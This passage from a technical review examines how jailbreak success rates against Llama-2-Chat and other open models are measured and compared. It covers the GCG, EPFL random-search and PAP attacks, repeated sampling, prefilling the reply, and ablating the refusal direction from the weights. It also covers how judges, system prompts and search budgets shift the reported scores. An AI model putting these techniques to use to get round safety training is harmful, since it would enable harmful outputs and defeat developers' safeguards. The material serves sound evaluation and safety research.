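Huang, Gupta and colleagues varied the decoding and left the wording of the requests unchanged. Their 49 settings covered a range of temperatures and two ways of restricting the choice to likely tokens. One keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and the other keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. The researchers also ran the models with and without a system prompt.

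The attack sampled eight replies per setting, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the reply that looked most harmful, and a separate classifier decided whether it counted as a success. On Llama-2-Chat 13B, the paper reported success rates of 89% for this method and 31% for GCG, and concluded that its own attack was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that GCG got only one reply per request, using the suffix it had reached after 500 steps. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies.

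To isolate the effect of the settings, they reran the experiment on the same 100 requests but sampled 49 replies under every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, a single reply succeeded around 20% of the time under almost all settings, and this rate changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose much more as the temperature increased.

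The two results are compatible because the same average success rate can come from very different distributions across requests. Suppose 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% with one reply and still 20% with 49. If instead every request succeeds a fifth of the time, the rate with one reply is again 20%, but nearly all the requests succeed at least once in 49 replies. Raising the temperature moved the model some way from the first case towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

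Most of the 89% on this model therefore comes from choosing the best of many replies, and little comes from changing one decoding setting. The settings still matter indirectly, because extra replies help only if they differ. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a higher temperature raised the success rate for single replies more clearly than on this model.

The rerun did not compare results with and without the system prompt, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the prompt. That effect would be hard to express as a single number of percentage points, because it depends on the number of replies. Suppose that removing the prompt raises a request's chance of success from 0% to 2%. A test with one reply would barely register the change, while 392 replies would almost certainly include a success. That result would require both removing the prompt and sampling repeatedly.

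### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues use the dispute over GCG as one example in a broader argument. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the kind of harm, the requests an attacker might make and the conditions of the attack. A comparison of success rates is sound only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate measures its own probability accurately.

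The comparison between 89% and 31% fails the first condition because one number describes the best of 392 replies and the other describes a single reply. Even a perfect judge and an unlimited supply of requests wouldn't remove that difference. Confidence intervals don't help either, since they only show how precise each number is. For a fairer test, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the 500 suffixes GCG tries during its search and counting a success if any of them works.

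Chouldechova and colleagues give the EPFL attack as another example. Junjie Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaks, allowing about 50 attempts per request, and the EPFL attack had the highest success rate, at 88%. As a baseline, they sent each request to the model once without any attack, which gave 31% on Llama-2-Chat 7B. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each plain request at a temperature of 2.0, the baseline rose to 83%. Most of the attack's apparent advantage could therefore have come from comparing 50 attempts with one. The remaining five-point gap means little because the two teams used different judges.

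This example is weaker evidence against the EPFL result than it looks, because many of the 160 requests in that benchmark were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in only one case. If a model eventually answers a harmless question, its safety training hasn't failed, so this example can't show that repeated sampling would do nearly as well as the EPFL attack on AdvBench.

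### Asking the same question 100 times

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a more relevant test. They took the 50-request subset of AdvBench and asked Llama-2-Chat 7B each question 100 times, with no template, suffix or rewriting. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, the program they used to run the model. With one reply per request, all three of their automated judges had given a success rate of 0%. With 100 replies, the rate depended heavily on who was judging:

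| Judge | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3, a language model | 50% |
| One author reading the replies | about 42% |

Some of the replies that the phrase list counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

Repeated attempts make mistakes like this more serious. If a judge wrongly accepts a share f of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in k replies is 1 − (1 − f)^k. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance is 39% for 100 replies and 87% for 400. PAP is also vulnerable, because it stops as soon as GPT-4 accepts a reply and counts that same verdict as its result.

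Huang, Gupta and colleagues built the trained classifier in the table for their decoding study. Here it counted almost twice as many successes as the person reading the replies. The 89% in their study may therefore be too high, although they tested a different model size on other requests. The manual count also has weaknesses, since Nguyen and colleagues describe it as informal and based on one author's subjective judgment.

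If all the requests were equally hard, a success chance of about 0.5% per reply would be enough to produce a rate of about 42%. A test with one reply to each of the 50 requests would then have a 76% chance of finding no successes, so finding none is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training makes harmful answers unlikely but not impossible. They offer this as a hypothesis because extra sampling may instead produce odd replies that a judge happens to mark as harmful. Qwen3's close agreement with the manual review somewhat supports their explanation.

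### Why many attempts can be a fair test

None of this invalidates an any-of-k score. Feng and colleagues argue that real attackers can automate thousands of attempts, so a score for many attempts reflects the practical danger better than a score for one.

Their argument is especially strong for Llama-2-Chat because anyone can download it and run it on their own computer, where no company can limit the number of attempts or close the account. The attacker must find the useful reply among hundreds of refusals and failures, but Huang, Gupta and colleagues showed that a scoring model can do most of the searching.

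Chouldechova and colleagues object to unequal comparisons, but they don't claim that one attempt is the right number. A one-attempt score estimates how often the model complies when asked once, while an any-of-100 score estimates how many requests a persistent attacker could eventually get answered. A developer might reasonably want both.

The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack looks best. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random changes to a prompt's spelling and formatting did worse than a more sophisticated attack when one attempt was allowed, but better when 15 were. Nguyen and colleagues found another reversal on Vicuna. An attack built on nested fictional scenes scored 32% with one reply per request, while one that repeatedly reworded the request scored 64% with up to 25. When both were limited to five replies, the nested-scene attack scored 66% and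 the rewording attack 16%. The rewording attack was also cut from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies doesn't explain the whole change.

For this reason, a plot of success against the number of attempts is more useful than a single success rate. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend trying the plain request as many times as the attack. Otherwise readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from the attack's prompts and how much from asking repeatedly.

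### How much of the reversal repeated attempts explain

PAP's 92% was the highest published score for Llama-2-Chat 7B before the EPFL attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that their result is much stronger because their attack reaches 100% with one restart, while PAP reaches 46%.

That comparison has the flaw that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. One PAP restart is a pass of at most 40 prompts, while one run of random search can query the model 10,000 times. Ten PAP passes therefore use at most 400 prompts, a twenty-fifth as many. But most random search queries only read off a probability, whereas each PAP prompt needs a full reply and a verdict from GPT-4. Because the two kinds of restart differ so much, comparing one with ten doesn't show which attack is more efficient.

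Restarts might have raised GCG's scores considerably, but the evidence is mixed. Jeong and colleagues ran plain GCG five times, with an average score of 54% and a best score of 68%. Counting a request as broken if any of the five runs worked would raise the score to at least 68%, and to about 98% if the runs were independent and all requests equally hard. But when Zeng and colleagues pooled three runs of GCG on Llama-2-Chat 7B, the combined success rate was only 16%.

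On JailbreakBench, GCG scored 3% and the EPFL attack scored 90%. GCG would have needed at least 76 independent runs per request to reach 90%, assuming all requests were equally hard. Any differences in difficulty would raise that number. Sampling more replies to the same prompt would not have helped, because the test used greedy decoding.

Repeated attempts therefore explain much of the 89% and 92% that researchers had reported before April 2024, but little of what the EPFL attack added. Restarts can't explain the result on the 7-billion-parameter model, where a single run starting from a borrowed suffix was enough for every request. Their role is less certain for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, because Andriushchenko and colleagues write that one run was enough in most cases but don't give a one-run score for either size.

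## Why the same attack scores differently from paper to paper

*Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) lists five published success rates for GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, whose own version of GCG barely worked on newer models, suggest that the spread comes mostly from the randomness of the search. But the figures span 64 points, while the five random seeds that Jeong and colleagues tried gave scores within 24 points of each other.

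### Where the five figures come from

The 88% is the original GCG paper's score for one shared suffix on the 25 requests used to train it. The score was 56% with a separate suffix for each request, which is how most later papers ran GCG. With 56% in place of 88%, the list would run from 23.7% to 68%.

The other four figures come from papers that introduced rival attacks and used GCG for comparison. The 68% is from *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024), whose method adjusts continuous values and then converts them into fluent text, instead of swapping one token at a time. The 43% is from the paper on AutoDAN, the attack that mutates hand-written jailbreaks. The 33% is from the paper on a different attack, also called AutoDAN, which extends GCG to write readable prompts. The 23.7% is from the AdvPrompter paper.

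The 68% is 12 points above the score that the original GCG paper reported with individual suffixes, even though researchers presenting a new attack have little reason to spend weeks tuning an old one and might be expected to report low scores for it.

The papers also differ in their set-ups. Wang and colleagues note that the first AutoDAN paper left out Llama-2-Chat's system prompt. According to Mazeika and colleagues, that paper used two judges: a list of refusal phrases, and an OpenAI model that was given the prompt and the reply but no separate description of the harmful task.

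The table compares six GCG results on Llama-2-Chat 7B whose settings are better documented. The budget is the number of steps times the number of candidates per step.

| Score | Source | Requests | Suffix | System prompt | Budget | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Zou and colleagues | 25 from AdvBench, used in the search | Shared | Default chat format | 500 × 512 | Refusal phrases |
| 56% | Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | Individual | Default chat format | 500 × 512 | Refusal phrases |
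| 48% | Wang and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | Individual | None | 500 × 256 | GPT-4 |
| 46% | Wang and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | Individual | Meta's | 1,000 × 256 | GPT-4 |
| 4.2% | Wan and colleagues (discussed below) | All 520 from AdvBench | Individual | Not stated | 100 × 64 | A person |
| 3% | Chao and colleagues | 100 from JailbreakBench | Individual | Meta's | 500 × 512 | Llama-3-70B |

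The name "GCG" covers several different programs. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis wrote their own version, which uses suffixes of at most 10 tokens instead of the original 20, draws replacements from the 2,048 most promising tokens instead of 256, and stops after 100 steps without improvement. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B, its individual suffixes succeeded about as often as the request alone, which failed more than 93% of the time. They acknowledge that stopping early may have weakened the search and ask readers to treat their comparisons as relative to this version of GCG.

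### Shared and individual suffixes

Wang and colleagues found a larger gap between individual and shared suffixes than the original GCG paper did. Their individual suffixes succeeded on 48% of requests to Llama-2-Chat 7B, while a shared suffix succeeded on 96% of the requests used to build it and 87% of the others. But in HarmBench's tests, individual suffixes did better than shared ones.

Part of the explanation is that Wang and colleagues ran the shared search ten times and kept the suffix that did best on the training requests. The search adds a second request only after breaking the first, so an unlucky run can spend all 500 steps on one request and produce a suffix that is unlikely to work on others. Choosing the best run avoids these failures, but the resulting score no longer describes a typical run. If only one run in five finds a widely effective suffix, ten runs will include at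 least one such suffix about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89).

The choice of requests probably matters too. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviors among AdvBench's 520 requests. So when researchers train a shared suffix on 25 of those requests and test it on "held-out" ones, the test repeats many of the same tasks in slightly different words. HarmBench's requests are all distinct, which makes its test harder for a shared suffix.

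The duplicates can also make a test on all 520 AdvBench requests less precise than its size suggests. If the model treats near-copies alike, most of the requests added by going from 50 to 520 provide little new information.

### Eight judges on the same replies

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on judging, because it scored the same replies with different judges. It tested two attacks on Llama-2-Chat 7B and Llama-3-8B, using all 520 AdvBench requests. One was GCG, cut down to 100 steps with 64 candidates each, or about 6,400 evaluations per request, which is a fortieth of the usual budget. The other was refusal ablation, which changes the model's internal calculations to suppress refusals.

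This gave 2,080 replies. Eight automated judges scored all of them, and the first author read the 1,040 GCG replies and labeled each one a success or a failure. The judges were a refusal-phrase list, three classifiers (Llama Guard 3, HarmBench's classifier and OpenAI's moderation service) and four sets of instructions for GPT-4o taken from earlier papers. These are the success rates in percent, with each judge's errors on the GCG replies, counted against the human labels for both models together:

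| Judge | GCG, Llama-2 | GCG, Llama-3 | Successes missed | Failures accepted | Ablation, Llama-2 | Ablation, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.2 | 5.0 | | | | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7 | 6.3 | 7 | 27 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 3 | 20 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 | 21 | 6 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| OpenAI moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 | 35 | 45 | 66.2 | 65.8 |
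| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6 | 4.6 | 16 | 16 | 88.5 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4 | 5.2 | 10 | 12 | 89.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7 | 24 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4 | 4.6 | 9 | 8 | 86.5 | 91.3 |

The judges' scores vary widely relative to the human score. On Llama-2-Chat, the highest is nearly twice the lowest, but the range is only 3.5% to 6.7% because most replies were plain refusals. All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies from the two models, so even counting a reply as a success whenever any judge accepted it would give only 11.7%.

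Which model appeared easier to attack depended on the judge. HarmBench's classifier gave a higher attack success rate for Llama-2-Chat (4.4%) than for Llama-3 (1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation service gave a higher rate for Llama-3 (7.7%) than for Llama-2-Chat (3.5%). The human labels showed little difference, with 22 successes on one model and 26 on the other.

Different errors produced the two rankings. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama-3, and 14 of those were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The moderation service scored each reply without the request and flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the person had not counted as successes. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons, and the service apparently flagged them because of their topic.

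Judges disagree partly about what should count as harm. In one case, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Llama Guard and the moderation service flagged the violence in it, while HarmBench's classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as a parody that would mislead nobody. Wan and colleagues agreed with the second view. For requests about weapons or hacking, they counted any reply that gave steps towards the goal as harmful, even if the steps would not work. For milder requests such as fake news, they counted a reply as harmful only if it could cause harm.

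The choice of cutoff can matter more than the choice of judge. One set of instructions had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the maximum score, as some papers do, lowered it to 1.3%.

Many papers don't give readers enough information to detect such differences. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacks of this kind and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five wrote their own. Most of the rest either took a definition from earlier work or relied on the judging model's classifications.

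The human labels are also limited because they come from one person, who could not always tell whether a claim was false, for example when it was about an unfamiliar country. That person labeled none of the refusal-ablation replies, so nobody knows which judge was most accurate on those.

Still, GCG probably scored only about 4% here because of its small search budget. Several groups that ran it for 500 steps with at least 256 candidates got scores of around 50%. Strict judging can't be the reason, because refusal ablation succeeded on 66% to 92% of the same 520 requests with the same judges, which shows that Llama-2-Chat could produce replies they would accept.

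### The length of the reply

Researchers usually cut off the model's reply after a fixed number of tokens, and papers rarely use the same number. Mazeika and colleagues found that this choice alone could change the success rate by up to 30% when the judge was a list of refusal phrases. They set the length at 512 tokens for HarmBench, while JailbreakBench uses 150.

With a phrase list, the direction of the effect is predictable. Under greedy decoding, a longer reply is the shorter one with more text added. Any refusal phrase in the first 150 tokens is still there at 512, and the extra text may contain another. If T is the length of the reply, then

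$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{phrases}}(T_2) \le \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{phrases}}(T_1) \quad \text{whenever } T_2 > T_1$$

Scores from a judge that looks for harmful content tend to move the other way, because a short reply may end before the model has written anything useful. Two papers could therefore report different scores for equally effective attacks on the same model simply because one paper allowed longer replies.

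Searching for refusal phrases can overstate an attack's success when a model agrees first and refuses later. Wang and colleagues searched only the first few words of each reply for these phrases, and also had GPT-4 judge the same replies. On Gemma-7B, GCG scored 90% by the phrase list and 63% by GPT-4. They attribute gaps like this to late refusals and incomplete answers.

The same two judges scored GCG at 51% and 48% on Llama-2-Chat 7B. If the model had often started to comply and then refused, GPT-4's score would have been much lower than the phrase list's, so late refusals probably explain little of the spread in GCG's scores on this model. They matter more for some other attacks, such as AutoDAN, which scored 56% on the same model by the phrase list but only 35% by GPT-4.

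### The system prompt

Leaving out Meta's default system prompt ought to make attacks easier. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests without it and then repeated them with it. For the second set they also doubled the number of steps, because they found that the searches took longer to settle. These are GPT-4's scores:

| Model | GCG, no system prompt, 500 steps | GCG, with it, 1,000 steps | Attention term, no system prompt, 500 steps | Attention term, with it, 1,000 steps |
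|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 48% | 46% | 58% | 57% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 47% | 56% | 51% | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% | 35% | 45% | 36% |

The runs with the system prompt also used more steps, so the table can't isolate the prompt's effect. The prompt may have lowered the scores while the extra steps raised them. On the 13-billion-parameter model, GCG did better with the prompt than without it, which must be due to the extra steps or to luck. With 100 requests, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so luck could easily produce most of these differences.

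Results from separate groups suggest that Meta's system prompt has only a modest effect on the attack's success rate against the 7-billion-parameter model. Sitawarin and colleagues kept the system prompt and got 56% after 500 steps, while Jeong and colleagues left it out and averaged 54% over five seeds. The two groups used different judges, but a very protective system prompt should still have produced a visible gap.

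For Llama-3-8B, even the direction of the change depends on the judge. When Wang and colleagues added the prompt and the extra steps, GCG's success rate fell from 42% to 35% when judged by GPT-4, but rose from 50% to 67% when judged by the phrase list. The prompt may have led the model to write more evasive replies, which avoid the usual refusal phrases without answering the question.

The system prompt could still weaken other attacks. GCG optimizes its suffix with the prompt in place, so it can find one that overcomes the prompt. A fixed template or a suffix found without the prompt isn't adapted to it, so its success rate might fall far more when the prompt is added.

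### Chat format and re-tokenization

The software around a chat model normally adds the markers that separate one message from the next. An attack program has to reproduce these markers exactly, and a mistake may go unnoticed because the model will reply to almost anything. For example, one of the FastChat versions mentioned earlier silently dropped Meta's system prompt. The format also varies between generations of a model. Llama 3's format differs so much from Llama 2's that Wang and colleagues decided not to use the Llama 2 system prompt with Llama 3 in their main tests.

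No experiment here directly measures how format errors affect Llama-2-Chat, but Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested a closely related change on newer models. They moved the attacker's text from the user's turn to the start of the model's turn. A standard compliant opening placed there succeeded on about 75% of 100 AdvBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B, while their GCG suffixes, which stayed in the user's turn, hardly worked. A program that accidentally put a suffix on the wrong side of the marker between the turns would therefore run a different kind of attack, one that most jailbreak tests forbid.

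Small details of layout also mattered. On Qwen3-8B, one opening succeeded on 61% of requests, while a variant that differed only in its final punctuation and spacing succeeded on 98%. On Gemma-7B, the two versions succeeded about equally often. A paper that reported either version under the same name would mislead readers about how robust Qwen3-8B was.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also describe an error of their own. They ran a version of GCG with a target meant for a different attack. The target began in the middle of a sentence, as if the model had already said something, and they expected it to do worse. On Qwen3-8B it succeeded on 57 of 100 test requests, while the intended target had succeeded on one. They suspect that the search with the intended target had failed, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. The accident still shows that a configuration error can raise a score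 by more than 50 points.

Re-tokenization causes a subtler problem. GCG searches over tokens, but a user sends text, which the model's tokenizer splits into tokens again, and the new sequence may differ slightly from the one GCG found. For instance, a tokenizer might have a single token for a file extension but split the same characters in two when they follow a space. If the attack relied on the exact sequence, it may no longer work.

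An attack's score depends partly on whether researchers convert the suffix to text before the final test. If they do, some attacks that succeeded during the search fail. If they feed in the tokens directly, the score may include suffixes that no user could type.

The usual remedy is to convert each candidate suffix to text and back to tokens during the search, and discard any that change. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis applied this filter to the whole prompt, because an unstable suffix can also change the tokens around it. On Llama-3.1-8B they had to replace GCG's standard starting suffix, a row of exclamation marks, because the conversion changed its tokens. Wan and colleagues switched the filter off for Llama-3 but not for Llama-2-Chat, which makes their comparison of the two models a little less even. Neither paper compares success rates with and without the filter, so they don't show how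 much re-tokenization lowers those rates.

### Which gaps each difference could produce

Some of these differences change how strong the attack is, and others change only how researchers count its successes. A larger budget, better luck, or a suffix trained on many requests can produce prompts that work where earlier ones failed. A more lenient judge gives the same prompts a higher score, and so does a shorter reply limit if the judge checks replies against a list of refusal phrases. The system prompt is a third kind of difference, because it changes the model under attack.

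For GCG on Llama-2-Chat 7B, the choice of judge seems to matter least. Changing the judge moved the score by 3 to 5 points in tests by Wang and colleagues and by about 3 points in tests by Wan and colleagues. A different judge could account for the gap between 43% and 48%, but not the one between 56% and 23.7%.

Luck can change the score more. The five seeds that Jeong and colleagues tried scored between 44% and 68%, so the same program could have produced both the 68% from Guo and colleagues and the original 56%. The 43% from the AutoDAN paper is just below that range. But the range comes from tests with 50 requests, and luck averages out over larger sets. The 33% and 23.7% are well below the lowest seed's score, so a weaker search or a difference in set-up is a more likely explanation for them than luck.

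The search budget affects GCG's success rate very unevenly. Wang and colleagues used half the usual number of candidates and still got 48%, while Wan and colleagues used a fortieth of the usual evaluations and got about 4%. The gap of about 44 points is an upper estimate of the smaller budget's effect, because the tests also differed in other ways. These results suggest that GCG almost never breaks this model below a certain amount of search, and that above some higher level more steps hardly help.

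JailbreakBench's 3% is the hardest figure to explain. Its version of GCG had the full budget, and Wang and colleagues got 46% with the same system prompt. The choice of requests can't explain the gap either. Of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, 18 came from AdvBench, and GCG succeeded on only one of those. If its true success rate on them had been 46%, the chance of at most one success would have been about 1 in 4,000. Counting the successes that the judge missed would raise the 3% only to about 5%.

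That leaves some 40 points to be explained by details of the set-up. The chat format, the target and re-tokenization are all plausible causes, since each can break an attack without producing an error message, but this explanation rests on elimination rather than a direct test. So the gap between 3% and the EPFL attack's 90% probably overstates how much better the EPFL attack is than a well-run GCG, even though both figures come from the same requests and the same judge.

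### Whether a lenient judge explains the 100%

If judges can disagree this much, the EPFL attack's 50 successes out of 50 might owe something to a generous one. Suppose the attack really succeeds on a share s of requests, and the judge accepts every success but also wrongly accepts a share f of the failures. With one verdict per request, the chance of a perfect score on 50 requests is

$$\big(s + (1 - s)f\big)^{50}$$

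If s is 54%, GCG's published score on the same requests, the judge would have to count about 87% of failed attempts as successes (f) for a perfect score to have even a 5% chance.

A refusal-phrase list can be almost that bad. When Mazeika and colleagues tested one on random harmless paragraphs, it classified only 28% of them correctly and counted the rest as successful attacks. This casts more doubt on the early GCG scores, which relied on such lists, than on the EPFL result. A GPT-4 judge with the PAIR paper's instructions made no mistakes on the harmless paragraphs, but it wrongly accepted about 21% of harmful texts that answered a different request.

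An error rate of 21% is far below 87%, but an attack that keeps submitting replies until the judge accepts one gives the judge many chances to be wrong. Given ten independent failed replies, a judge with that error rate would accept at least one 91% of the time. The formula alone therefore can't rule out leniency when an attack uses its judge to decide when to stop.

Reading the replies is a better check. Andriushchenko and colleagues read theirs and estimated that fewer than 5% of the successes GPT-4 counted on this model were false, which would be at most two of the 50. The success rate was still 88% under their strictest judge, so a lenient judge could account for between 0 and 12 of the 100 percentage points reported on the 7-billion-parameter model.

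The attackers ran those checks themselves, but Boreiko and colleagues, a separate group, measured their 82% with HarmBench's classifier. When Wan and colleagues tested that classifier, it missed 21 real successes and wrongly counted only 6 failures as successes, so its more common error would make an attack look weaker than it is.

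## What the model's internals show about its refusals

In many tests on Llama-2-Chat 7B, GCG failed on about half of the requests. Either safety training had left the model unable to answer them, or it could still answer and the search had missed the prompts that would work. A failed text attack is consistent with both explanations. Researchers who can read or change the model's internal calculations can test the first one directly. If a small change brings the answers back, the model was still able to give them.

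### What safety training changed

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI set, and 96% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They suspected that safety training had changed little beyond these openings.

To check, they compared the chat model with the raw Llama 2 model that Meta had started from. A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 wrote a harmful answer y to each instruction x. Qi and colleagues fed these answers to both models and compared their predictions for each next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

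$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{raw}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here y_{<k} is the part of the answer before position k, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero where the two models make identical predictions. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so after the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued it much as the raw model would.

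This curve alone isn't conclusive, because part of the decline may have nothing to do with safety. Qi and colleagues note that earlier work had found that chat models and their raw versions also grow more alike as an ordinary reply goes on.

In a second experiment, the raw model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. When the researchers started its replies with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A few words at the start therefore reproduced most of the trained model's safety. The raw model had already learned from its training text how a sentence that starts with an apology usually continues.

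Meta's training methods make this outcome plausible. Annotators don't naturally write a reply that starts with dangerous instructions and then turns into a refusal. And once nearly all of the model's own replies open with a refusal, reinforcement learning hardly ever encounters a harmful opening and so can't penalize what would follow it. The probability of a harmful answer h_1, …, h_H is

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_2, \dots, h_H \mid x, h_1)$$

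and training can make this product tiny by shrinking the first factor alone.

### Supplying the opening

If the second factor is still large, an attacker only has to get past the first. Anyone with the model's weights can do this by prefilling, or writing the start of the reply. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-Chat 7B, run without a system prompt, the first few tokens of each harmful answer and let it continue. GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

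They also gave the model extra training on 256 harmful instructions. Half the time it had to refuse at once, and half the time it had to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. These are the attack success rates before and after, in percent:

| Attack | Original model | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 tokens supplied | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 tokens supplied | 56.1 | 3.4 |
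| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, shared suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, shared suffix, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Most harmful of many sampled replies, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |

Without any attack, the original model answered at most 1.5% of the instructions. Supplying five tokens was enough to make it answer about two-fifths of the set, so it could clearly still write those answers.

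But the rate levels off at 57%, and the remaining replies either went back to refusing or fell short of the top score. The raw model reached only 69% with the same judge and no supplied opening, so some of the shortfall may come from weak answers rather than refusals.

Retraining gives similar evidence. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat 7B on 100 harmful questions with answers, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six updates. Six updates are unlikely to have taught the model much about hundreds of other harmful tasks. A full run of this training raised the rate to 88.9%, but only to 4.6% when the researchers kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens of a reply close to their original values and left later tokens almost free to change. This suggests that the refusals did not depend on the whole reply.

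The first-token account also helps explain why attacks can succeed by optimizing for the opening of a response, as GCG does, or even for one token, as the EPFL random search does. Safety training mostly changed how the model opens its responses. The extra training tests this idea, because an attack that relies on the model continuing from a compliant start should succeed less often once the model has learned to refuse after such a start. GCG's success rate on AdvBench did fall, from 65.6% to 19.0%. But half of the extra training was ordinary refusal practice, which may explain part of the drop, and the researchers did not adapt GCG to the new model.

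Prefilling had a success rate of only 57%, while the EPFL attack reached 100%. The two tests used different requests, but the EPFL attack's template probably matters as well. It stays in the prompt while the model writes the whole reply, so it can keep steering the model after the first token. With prefilling, the request still looks harmful, which can counteract the supplied opening.

Some GCG runs never converged, so Qi and colleagues ran the attack ten times on each model and averaged the best three. All ten runs used the same model and training requests, so the model's abilities can't explain why only some of them failed. This suggests that those failures came from the search.

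*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) treats shallowness as a matter of degree, measuring how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. For tokens 20 to 100, a standard preference-training method scored 3.3 on average across three models, while a version that presented the training examples in stages scored 9.0. Standard training therefore had some effect well beyond the opening, but much less than it could have had.

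*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupts a model's harmful reply with the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, then reads the model's internal state at those tokens. Harmful and harmless replies become easier to tell apart from this state as the replies get longer. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer while its internal state contains a clear signal that the answer is harmful. On this evidence, safety training is shallow mainly in its effect on behavior.

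### Removing the refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the computation that produces a refusal and tried to switch it off. They studied 13 open chat models, including all three sizes of Llama-2-Chat.

As a model processes a prompt, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which every layer updates. The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. For each layer l and token position i, they subtracted one average from the other:

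$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in \text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in \text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Each result is a candidate direction. The researchers tested every candidate on 64 further instructions. A candidate passed if adding it to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it left the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged. Of the candidates that passed, the researchers chose the one whose removal reduced refusals most. For Llama-2-Chat 7B, the chosen direction came from the last token before the reply, a little under halfway through the model's 32 layers.

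To remove the direction, they scaled it to length 1, giving r̂, and changed every activation x at every layer and position to

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} x)$$

If r̂ lined up with the first number in the list, this would set that number to zero and leave the others unchanged. Editing the weights achieves the same result permanently, and doing so for a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so the edit had not simply damaged the model.

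Arditi and colleagues then tested the edited models on 159 HarmBench requests, using HarmBench's classifier as the judge. The last column gives HarmBench's scores for GCG on the unedited models:

| Model | Direction removed, no system prompt | Direction removed, Meta's system prompt | GCG, Meta's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% | 28.0% |
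| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% | 36.0% |

Without the system prompt, deleting one direction made the models comply with 61% to 80% of the requests, so the models had evidently kept the ability to answer most of them. Wan and colleagues' scores for refusal ablation on the 7-billion-parameter model are broadly in line with these results.

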